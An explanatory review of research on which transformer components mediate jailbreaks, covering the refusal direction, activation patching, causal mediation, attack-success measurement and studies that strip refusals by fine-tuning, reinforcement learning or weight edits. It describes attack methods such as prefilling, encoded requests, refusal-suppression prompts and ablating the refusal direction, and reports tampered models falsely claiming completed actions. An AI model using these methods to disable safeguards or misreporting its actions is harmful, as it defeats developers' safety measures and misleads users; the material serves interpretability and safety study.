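# What successful attacks on a language model show about which of its components are responsible

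## Attacks, refusals and the parts of a language model

A jailbreak is a method of getting a language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In most jailbreaks, the user adds text to the request or rewrites it. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also get it to answer by changing its internal numbers while it runs. In both cases, some part of the computation differs from the one that ends in a refusal, and much recent research tries to identify that part.

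This research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Developers therefore don't choose where in the model refusal is produced, and researchers have to find it. A successful attack seems to offer a shortcut, because if disturbing a component stops the refusals, that component was presumably producing them. Whether this inference is sound depends on how these models work and on what "successful" means. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026. Experimenters use open-weight models because they need to read and overwrite internal states.

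### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it produces one new token at a time. It first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. Each token position has its own vector, and that vector passes up through a stack of layers (Llama-3-8B has 32). Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP, and each block adds its output to the vector it received:

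x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running vector the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier blocks have written, and it does no processing of its own. What a block writes stays there unless a later block writes its negative. Because the stream is a sum, the dot product of a component's output with a chosen direction gives that component's direct contribution along that direction. This measures only direct contributions. Later components read the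 sum through nonlinear operations, so changing one component's output also changes what they write.

The attention block consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs separately. A head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, write the output of a head at position i as

Head(x_i) = Σ_{j≤i} A_ij · W_OV · x_j, with A_ij = softmax(x_iᵀ · W_QK · x_j)

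Here W_QK and W_OV are matrices that are fixed after training. W_QK determines where the head attends by comparing the vector at position i with the vector at each position j to give a weight A_ij. W_OV determines what the head copies from those positions into the residual stream. The weights for one position sum to one, so when an attacker pads a request with extra text, any weight on the padding reduces the weight left for the request. A head's output can therefore fall either because the head attends elsewhere or because the vectors at the tokens it attends to have changed.

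An MLP transforms the vector at one position without access to other positions. Each of its neurons adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden Gate" to the position of the word "Bridge", and an MLP combines the two into the bridge in San Francisco. Since heads and neurons both add vectors to the same stream, *Weight Patching* (2026) treats them as units of the same kind, and an experimenter can intervene on either. Researchers have studied heads more than MLPs. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with MLPs, and Yin and colleagues leave them out of their analysis of jailbreaks, so a finding that certain heads are responsible does not rule out that an MLP also contributed.

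A chat model reads a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, formatted by a template. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, divide this sequence into system tokens, which carry the developer's standing instructions, instruction tokens, which carry the user's request, and post-instruction tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Researchers often take measurements at the post-instruction tokens for two reasons. These tokens are the same for every request, so any difference between requests in the vectors at those positions must have come through attention from earlier text. They are also the last tokens the model processes before its reply begins. Researchers do not all choose the same token, however. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads the last token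 of the prompt in Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B.

### How post-training produces refusals

A base model, which has had only its first round of training, continues text. It may follow a harmful request with an answer, more requests, or something else that often follows such text on the internet. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They fine-tune it on example conversations, including harmful requests followed by refusals, and many then use preference optimisation, which raises the probability of replies that people or other models rated higher. In a variant called Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles, and developers train it on the results.

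None of these methods targets a particular component. Training makes small changes to a very large number of weights, in whatever way makes refusals more probable on the training examples. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a survey of causal research on jailbreaks, reports two explanations of why the resulting refusals are fragile. The first is that the model's objectives compete, since it must continue text fluently, follow instructions and refuse. The second is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training before it, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Both explanations concern training. They predict that certain kinds of attack will work, but are compatible with almost any account of which heads or neurons those attacks affect.

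### Attacks sorted by what they change

Most published attacks change the prompt. Some use a search algorithm, often guided by the model's gradients, to find a suffix that makes a compliant reply more probable; the suffix usually reads as gibberish. Others put the request inside a role-play or a story, encode it, translate it into a language that the safety training barely covered, or spread it over several turns. Still others use a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies. None of these attacks changes the weights, so any change inside the model comes from the different tokens it reads.

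In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply in an agreeable tone, and the model continues from there. Asking in the prompt for a reply that opens a certain way is a weaker attack, because the model can refuse to write the opening.

Attacks on the activations need access to the running model. The experimenter sets chosen neurons to zero, pushes the output of chosen heads in some direction, or removes a direction from the residual stream. Attacks on the weights make a lasting change, by fine-tuning the model on a small set of harmful examples or by editing its matrices directly.

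Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a definition of attack that also includes changes to the system's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. This kind of attack deserves more attention than it gets in work on mechanisms. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one reply per request, their model judge counted no successes. With 100 replies per request, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, it found at least one success for half of the requests. Until the first token is sampled, a run that ends in a refusal and a run that ends in an answer to the same request are the same computation with the same internal states, so the different outcomes come from random sampling and not from a disrupted component.

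### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under an attack, as scored by a stated judge. If each of K tries at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison on Llama 2-13B-Chat of one method at 89% with another at 31%, although the first was allowed 392 replies per request and the second only one. They also sampled 50 replies to each of 160 undisguised requests on Llama 2-7B-Chat, at a very high temperature, and reached 83%. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88%, under a different judge. Some of these requests are hardly harmful, as they note, which inflates the figures.

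The choice of judge matters at least as much. The oldest method looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts every reply without one as a success. Newer methods ask a language model to grade the reply. The StrongREJECT instructions, which many studies follow, first ask whether the reply is a refusal and score it zero if so, then rate how specific and how convincing the rest is. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B and scored them in three ways. For four of the attacks, and for the bare requests, the averages over the three models were these:

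| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Model judge, StrongREJECT instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Optimised suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| No attack, one reply | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation is the best of the eight attacks by one measure and the worst by another. Most of this difference comes from replies that only translated the request back into English, which made up 31 of the 50 that the researchers reviewed from Vicuna. The classifier and the model judge also differ in more than strictness, since the classifier rates translation far higher and the fictional scenario far lower.

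Many replies are like those translations, neither refusals nor harmful help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges against human labels. One of its two datasets holds 330 replies by GPT-4o mini to jailbreak prompts. None are refusals, but people labelled only 73 as successful jailbreaks. About 35% of the replies in this set that the weakest judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. Such replies can mislead research on components, because an edit that damages a model's command of language will also stop it from producing refusal phrases, and a phrase-matching score will count the damage as a successful attack.

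A judge's mix of errors can also vary between models. If α is the true rate of success, the expected measured rate is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 would produce the first figure, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 would produce the second. The same could happen with two edits to one model, if one edit leads to the kind of rambling reply that the judge tends to pass.

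Experiments on a model's internals may involve thousands of separate interventions, and generating a full reply after each would take too long. Researchers therefore often look only at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. One common score adds up the probabilities of the tokens that typically open a refusal. Kumar and Ahuja instead measure how far the first-token distribution under a jailbreak is from the distribution for the plain request, which the model refuses. They checked that this tracks full replies in their setting. However, first-token scores measure only how a reply begins, and a model may begin agreeably and then decline. They also don't work when the attacker prefills the start of the answer, because the attacker has then chosen the first token.

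### The refusal direction

Much of this research relies on one construction, which goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran a chat model on each, and recorded the residual stream at the post-instruction positions. At a given layer and position the refusal direction is

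r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Each combination of layer and position yields a candidate. They tried the candidates on a separate set of requests and kept one per model: the one whose removal did most to stop refusals, provided that adding it could also induce refusals and that removing it left the model's output on harmless requests largely alone. Removal works by projection. With r scaled to length one, every residual-stream vector h becomes

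h′ = h − (r·h)r

so that r·h′ = r·h − (r·h)(r·r) = 0. The rest of the vector is untouched, but along this one axis all inputs now have the same value. Arditi and colleagues apply the operation at every layer and every token position. They also show that one can get the identical effect by editing the weights, taking r out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, which turns an attack on the activations into a permanent one.

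The experiments covered 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, some safety-trained by fine-tuning alone and others with preference optimisation. In all 13, removing the direction made the model answer most of the harmful requests it had been refusing, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. With the direction removed, Llama 2-7B answered about 80% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench set when it had no system prompt, but only about 23% with its default one, which contains explicit safety instructions. Some other part of Llama 2 could evidently still turn written instructions into refusals. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. Removing the direction had little effect on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, possibly because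 many of its questions touch on misinformation and stereotypes, topics on which chat models tend to refuse.

The name "refusal direction" is more specific than the method justifies. Arditi and colleagues call it a functional label and allow that the direction may represent harm or danger. The formula cannot distinguish these possibilities, because in a model that refuses harmful requests, the two sets of activations differ both in what the user asked and in what the model is about to do. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* applies the same formula to refused and non-refused prompts, so its "refusal direction" is a somewhat different quantity. Later work also found more than one direction. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal.

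### Entry, carrier and usual source

When someone says that an attack "targets" certain attention heads, they may mean that the perturbation entered the model at those heads, that those heads carried its effect through to the answer, or that those heads produce refusals when nobody is attacking the model.

The study by Yin and colleagues, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, shows why it helps to ask separately where an attack enters a model, which components carry its effect, and which components normally produce refusals. The attacks entered through the tokens of the template, the text wrapped around the harmful request. Those tokens lowered the output of a small group of attention heads, most of them in the early layers, while other heads in the middle layers responded as strongly as before or more strongly. When the researchers lowered the output of the early heads directly, with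 no attack in the prompt, the models began to answer harmful requests, so these heads may carry the attack's effect. Yin and colleagues claim only that this pathway is sufficient, and leave open whether real attacks rely on it. The result also doesn't establish that refusals normally come from the early heads, since a component can be able to block a process without running it.

Prefilling a model's answer does not change how it processes the prompt. Attention runs only backwards, so words placed in the reply cannot alter any vector at an earlier position. Every internal state from the first system token to the last post-instruction token is numerically identical to the corresponding state in the run that ends in a refusal. The attack therefore affects only what the model computes after those tokens.

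Internal edits raise the opposite difficulty, because the experimenter chooses where to intervene. An edit to eight heads acts on those heads, whatever they normally do. Removing the refusal direction acts on every layer and position at once, so its success doesn't indicate which head or MLP originally wrote the direction.

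## What it takes to hold a component responsible

The claim that a component is responsible for a successful attack is causal. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers worked out how to test such claims long before chat models existed. Their basic tool is the intervention, in which a researcher changes one thing, lets everything that depends on it run as usual, and sees whether the outcome changes.

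*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a system by its variables and by structural equations, each of which computes one variable from others. Let L stand for lightning, M for a dropped match and F for a forest fire, each with the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If either lightning or the match is enough to start a fire, F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, F = min(L, M). An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. To find out what would have happened without the match, we set M to 0 and recompute F. If there was also lightning, the forest still burns if either cause is enough, but not if both are needed.

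Transformers fit this scheme. Zhao and colleagues write one as a structural model whose variables are the neurons in each layer and whose equations come from that layer's computation. A researcher with a copy of the model has all the equations, whereas an epidemiologist never does. Assigning responsibility is still difficult because there are a great many variables, and "responsible" can mean several things when applied to any one of them.

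### A model with two components

Take an invented model in which only two components, A and B, write along the refusal direction. On a plain harmful request each writes 2. The model refuses if the sum exceeds 1.5, so it refuses this request with plenty to spare. An attack moves A's output to −1 and leaves B's at 2. The sum falls to 1, and the model answers. An experimenter could then try the following:

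| Request | Experimenter's change | A | B | Sum | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | None | 2 | 2 | 4 | Refusal |
| Attacked | None | −1 | 2 | 1 | Answer |
| Plain | Set A to zero | 0 | 2 | 2 | Refusal |
| Plain | Give A its value under attack | −1 | 2 | 1 | Answer |
| Attacked | Give A its plain value | 2 | 2 | 4 | Refusal |
| Plain | Push B to −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | Answer |

By construction, A is the only component that the attack changed. But a researcher who only set A to zero would see no effect and might conclude that A isn't responsible. The model answers only if the sum falls by at least 2.5. The attack lowers the sum by 3, while zeroing A lowers it by only 2. A component may therefore be responsible even if ablating it has no effect.

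A researcher who pushed B to −1 would make the opposite mistake. The edit shows that B can stop refusals, but B's output was 2 both with and without the attack, so the edit doesn't show how the attack succeeded. Only two of the interventions address that question. One gives A its attack value on the plain request, and the other restores A's plain value under attack. Both use values that A takes in one of the two runs.

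### Necessity and sufficiency

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In the example, each component is sufficient for refusal, because its contribution of 2 exceeds the threshold of 1.5. Neither is necessary on its own, but the pair is, since zeroing both leaves a sum of 0. As in the forest fire where either cause was enough, the everyday test of causation fails here. Under that test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so neither component would count.

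Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle such cases by counting something as a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some setting of the other variables. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change to create that dependence. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each of the eleven has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. The degree can also depend on which values the experimenter allows. Suppose A and B can only be on, at 2, or off, at 0. Refusal depends on A once B is off, which takes one change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If A can also take the value −1, refusal depends on A with no other change, and the degree rises to 1.

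Activation patching makes that choice less arbitrary because the replacement comes from another run of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that one can patch in two directions and that the results are not symmetric. In "noising", the experimenter copies a state from a run without the behaviour into a run that has it. If the behaviour breaks, the original state was necessary to maintain it. In "denoising", the experimenter copies a state from a run with the behaviour into a run without it. If the behaviour returns, the copied state was sufficient to restore it.

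With refusal as the behaviour, A passes both tests. Under noising, then, A is necessary for refusal, although under ablation it was not. The two results are compatible because the model still refuses when 0 replaces A's output, but not when −1 does. The label also depends on whether one is explaining the refusal or the attack's success. The experiment that shows A's normal state is necessary for refusal also shows that its attacked state is sufficient for an answer. Calling a head "necessary" therefore means little without saying which behaviour it is necessary for and what replaced its output.

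Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set a stricter standard. They sort evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which runs from correlations through interventions to counterfactuals, and illustrate it with refusal. If a classifier can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, that is a correlation, and an earlier layer may be driving both the activations and the refusals. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, that is an intervention effect, which holds for the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that the model's reply to a particular request would have been different if the component had been different. Testing that claim requires a model of what stays fixed when the component changes.

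Testing whether a component is responsible seems easier than it sounds for a single request, because a researcher can run the same request twice on the same weights with one state changed, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The researcher must still decide whether later components may react to the change, and the result may not carry over to the next request or jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, and found that about half could be read as stronger than their methods support. They judged the strength of a claim largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure probably reflects careless wording as well as overstated findings.

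### Total, direct and indirect effects

A component is a mediator if the attack affects the answer by changing that component. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, originally from 2001) explains the idea with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. One may want to know how much of the drug's total effect on the disease comes from the aspirin.

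For an attack, let Y be a score for refusal, such as the sum in the example. It depends on the request and on the state M of the component under study. M_plain is the state that the component takes on the plain request, and M_attack is the state that it takes on the attacked one. Pearl's definitions then become

Total effect: TE = Y(attack, M_attack) − Y(plain, M_plain)

Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(attack, M_plain) − Y(plain, M_plain)

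Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(plain, M_attack) − Y(plain, M_plain)

The natural direct effect is what the attack does while the component stays in its plain state. The natural indirect effect is what happens when the request stays plain and only the component changes to the state the attack would have given it. Both are averages over many requests. "Natural" means that the component takes a state it would have taken anyway. Pearl contrasts this with a controlled effect, where the experimenter fixes the value, for example by giving every patient the same dose of aspirin. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding variables constant can't block the direct path.

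In the example, TE = 1 − 4 = −3. For A:

NIE = (−1 + 2) − 4 = −3

NDE = (2 + 2) − 4 = 0

The whole effect passes through A. For B, the attacked state is the same as the plain one:

NIE = (2 + 2) − 4 = 0

NDE = (−1 + 2) − 4 = −3

None of the attack's effect passes through B. Pushing B to −1 also lowered the sum by 3, but these formulas don't use that result, because B never takes the value −1 under this attack. Measuring mediation requires patching in the values that components take under the attack.

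Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to language models. They studied gender bias in versions of GPT-2 with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured effects as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the text and set the neuron to the value it takes when the text has "man". They did the same with the attention patterns of heads, using sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, intervening on ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

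The standard design for testing whether a head mediates a jailbreak uses a plain request in place of "nurse", an attacked request in place of "man", and a refusal score in place of the ratio.

### Interaction and self-repair

In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that this holds in linear systems but not in general. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug does nothing for this patient without aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin also does nothing without the drug, the natural indirect effect is zero too. But the total effect is not zero, because the patient takes aspirin when given the drug and recovers.

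*Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) gives two ways to split a total effect into parts that add up to it. One measures the indirect effect without the treatment and the direct effect with the mediator at its treated value. The other measures the indirect effect with the treatment and the direct effect with the mediator at its untreated value. For Pearl's patient, one split makes the entire recovery direct and the other makes it entirely indirect. The two splits correspond to the two directions of patching. Copying a component's attacked state into the plain run gives the indirect effect without the attack, and restoring its plain state in the attacked run gives the indirect effect with the attack. If the two effects differ, the component interacts with something else that the attack changed, and its share can't be expressed as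 a single number.

Interactions between components make it just as hard to assign responsibility. When Vig and colleagues intervened on the neurons of the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 one at a time, the indirect effects summed to 4.0, but intervening on all of them together gave an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons reinforce one another. But part of the gap comes from measuring effects with a ratio of probabilities, because contributions that add up inside the model multiply in the ratio. Even without any interaction, many small contributions that sum to 4.0 on this measure would have a joint effect of roughly e⁴ − 1, or 54. This calculation is only a rough guide, since the published figures are averages over many sentences. For attention heads, where the effects were far smaller, the separate and joint figures differed by at most 11.3%.

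Self-repair is an interaction that makes components look less important than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. In one earlier study, the backups made up about 70% of what was lost. Suppose the example has a third component, C, which normally writes nothing but makes up 70% of any fall in A's output. Zeroing A now removes 2 and C adds back 1.4, so the sum is 3.4 instead of 2, and A's measured effect is 0.6. That correctly predicts how much the sum falls when A fails, but A contributes 2 when it works. Measuring the full 2 requires stopping C from reacting, which path patching does by letting a change in one component reach only one chosen later component.

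### Specificity and uniqueness

Editing a component can reduce refusals simply by damaging the model's command of language. To hold the component responsible for refusals, we therefore need to show that the edit reduces them more than a control intervention does and leaves replies to harmless requests intact.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies a strict version of the first condition to a different problem, whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on a misleading cue planted in the prompt. The paper requires that replacing the cue's internal representation with that of a different cue moves the explanation towards the new cue, and does so more than a matched intervention with no information about the cue. Showing that the explanation changes when an internal site is disturbed is not enough, because disturbing any site that matters for fluent writing would change it.

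Comparisons between plain and attacked requests need similar care. Patching isolates whatever differs between two prompts, so the choice of prompts affects which components it finds. Heimersheim and Nanda show that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching between English and Italian versions of the same sentence finds components that handle the language. A jailbreak that wraps a request in a story changes the prompt's length, style and apparent speaker as well as how likely the model is to answer. Some of the components that patching finds may therefore respond only to the story. Putting the same story around a harmless request would help identify them.

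Yin and colleagues' experiments on suppressed heads meet one of the two conditions for specificity. When they lowered the output of 21 selected heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model answered 99.5% of the harmful requests it had been refusing. It answered 4.0% after the same kind of intervention on 21 random heads. For 20 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 83.7% and 10.2%, and the random result was very unstable. The evidence on side effects is weaker. They print sample replies that stay coherent and on topic, but leave running standard ability tests on the edited models to future work.

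A site is unique if no other site works as well. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement because several components can pass tests of both necessity and sufficiency. In the example, A is the only mediator of the attack, but pushing B stops refusals equally well. Testing for uniqueness means repeating the intervention across a stated class of alternatives, such as every head in the model, and counting how many work as well as the favoured one. Researchers often skip this step when an edit succeeds. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) criticise this habit in work on editing facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

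### Why a yes-or-no outcome hides partial effects

In the invented model, zeroing A halves the refusal score from 4 to 2, but a judge who reads only the reply sees a refusal both before and after. Zhao and colleagues define the causal effect of a neuron as the difference between such a judge's verdicts before and after zeroing the neuron. By that definition, A and B both have zero effect on this request.

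The yes-or-no outcome is even more misleading when an attack spreads its effect over two components. Suppose an attack lowers A from 2 to −0.4 and B from 2 to 1.8. The sum is 1.4, and the model answers. Copying only A's new value into the plain run gives 1.6, and copying only B's gives 3.8. The model refuses in both cases, so neither component seems to matter. Restoring A under attack gives 3.8, and restoring B gives 1.6. Either change brings the refusal back, so the two components seem to matter equally. The score correctly shows that A accounts for 2.4 of the fall and B for 0.2. Averaging over many requests reduces the problem, because some will be close enough to the threshold for a partial effect to change the outcome, but the problem remains if the model refuses most of them by a wide margin.

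Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures when searching for components. They prefer the difference between the scores of two competing tokens before softmax. For refusal, these could be a token that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. Components add directly to these scores, but the effect on a token's probability depends on where it started. Adding 2 to the score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The difference between the scores can also shrink because an edit has damaged the model and flattened all its predictions. Researchers should therefore also check each score separately, and read full replies before concluding that the model has answered.

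### Tests for a claim of responsibility

Researchers seldom spell out the assumptions that take them from an experiment to a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on them; a further audit of 30 gave the same result. They propose that researchers list their assumptions, put at least one under stress, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For the claim that an attack works through a particular component, the tests are these:

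- The claim names the behaviour, the requests and the model, and states what replaces the component's output in each intervention.
- The attack changes the component's state. B fails here.
- Giving the component its attacked state on plain requests lowers a continuous refusal score, and full replies confirm that the model answers.
- Restoring its plain state under attack brings refusals back.
- The effect clearly exceeds that of matched edits to random components or in random directions.
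- Harmless requests still get normal replies under the same edit.
- The researchers have tried other sites in the same way and report how many do as well.
- The result holds for requests and attacks that played no part in choosing the component.

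## Comparing attacks that succeed equally often

Most tests of whether a component is responsible need access to the model's internal states, but the best-known explanation of jailbreaks came from researchers who could only send prompts and read replies. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all closed models that have long since been superseded. They proposed the two explanations of fragile refusals that later surveys repeat, "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalization". The latter means that safety training covers too few kinds of input.

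The researchers tested these ideas by changing one feature of a prompt at a time. One attack told the model to open its reply with a phrase that a refusal would rarely follow. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 7 of 32 requests (22%) under this attack, and to 2 (6%) when the required opening was only "Hello!". With so few requests, that gap could be partly luck. Another attack banned the usual wording of refusals. It succeeded on 8 of the requests (25%), and on none when the researchers reversed its rules. The first attack never worked on Claude v1.3.

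For mismatched generalisation, they encoded the request as a string of letters and digits and asked for the reply in the same code. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the code. That fits the hypothesis, since a model is vulnerable to this attack only if it learned the code in its earlier training. GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the reply was. Encoding both worked far more often than these separate results would suggest, so there is no good way to divide the success between them.

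Both hypotheses explain why certain prompts work, but neither identifies the component responsible. For example, the instruction to open with an agreeable phrase might change how the model processes the request, or it might do nothing until the model has written the phrase and has to continue from it. Swapping the phrase for "Hello!" would lower the success rate in either case. Wei and colleagues say they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because the models were closed, and they leave open whether anyone can interpret the results of safety training mechanistically.

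Researchers still use these hypotheses. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model may resist individually. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues that a failure to generalise can't be the full explanation, because a jailbreak that works on one model is more likely to work on another if the two represent prompts similarly. The two accounts are compatible, because if safety training fails to generalise to the same inputs in two similar models, the same jailbreaks should work on both.

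### Three ways to remove a model's refusals

Comparing attacks is more informative when they start from the same model and end at about the same level of harm. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed the refusals of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate harmful replies to 64 requests. In reinforcement learning, they had the model write its own replies to harmful requests and rewarded those that a judge model rated as worse violations of a safety policy. The third method was to edit the weights so that they no longer wrote along the refusal direction.

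GPT-4o mini graded the resulting models' replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and all six models scored close to 5. This is an average severity and not an attack success rate, but it leaves little to choose between the methods. Ordinary ability tests do separate them. Averaging the published scores on five tests of science questions and common sense gives these figures:

| Model | Original | Reinforcement learning | Direction removed | Supervised fine-tuning |
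| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9 | 63.1 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 50.6 |

Fine-tuning did the most damage in both model families. The damage was far greater in Llama, whose score on the easier set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 42.4.

Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models to judge harmful requests without answering them. Each model rated how clearly a request broke safety policy, how firmly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance an answer would contain. Both models' ratings stayed close to those of the original models after reinforcement learning but collapsed after fine-tuning. Removing the refusal direction lowered the ratings somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

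The reinforcement-trained models therefore answer requests that, when asked, they rate as ones to refuse. This counts against the idea that a model answers harmful requests only once it has stopped recognising them as harmful. The evidence would be stronger if the models had also rated harmless requests, because a model that rated every request as dangerous would give the same result. The collapse after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because a model that has lost so much general ability may just have become bad at using a rating scale.

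The models' descriptions of themselves did not predict their behavior. In the sample replies, Llama described itself as more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests, even before anyone had tampered with it. The Qwen models mostly rated themselves very likely to refuse, including those that almost never refused.

Another side effect of reinforcement learning was that the models claimed to have completed actions they had no means of performing and made up facts about things that don't exist. Further training greatly reduced these false claims without bringing refusals back, so how often a model makes such claims can change without changing how readily it answers harmful requests.

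### Asking the models to reflect

If a model still recognises harm, a reminder might be enough to make it refuse. Kabir and Tiganj tested this by telling the models to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. They report that this strongly suppressed harmful answers after reinforcement learning and had a "negligible" effect after fine-tuning. Their own figures support only half of that contrast. The table gives the average harmfulness score without and with the instruction, in the current version of the paper and in an earlier one:

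| Model and method | Current version | Earlier version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.00 to 1.00 | 4.99 to 1.53 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.00 to 2.70 | 4.98 to 2.56 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 4.8 to 4.1 | 4.54 to 4.29 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 4.9 to 2.5 | 4.83 to 4.78 |

The difference is large for Qwen, but the current figures for Llama show almost none, with a fall of 2.3 points after reinforcement learning and 2.4 after fine-tuning. The word "negligible" fits the earlier figures and was probably left over from them. No training runs were repeated, so we can't tell whether 2.5 or 4.78 is more typical of a fine-tuned Llama.

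The Llama result also weakens the proposed explanation that fine-tuned models don't respond to reflection because they have lost their internal representation of harm. The fine-tuned Llama rated requests badly but still responded to reflection. Besides prompting a judgement, the reflection instruction raises the possibility of refusing, and a model might refuse more often because it follows that hint. Part of Qwen's contrast could therefore come from fine-tuning damaging its ability to follow instructions.

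### Drift and repair

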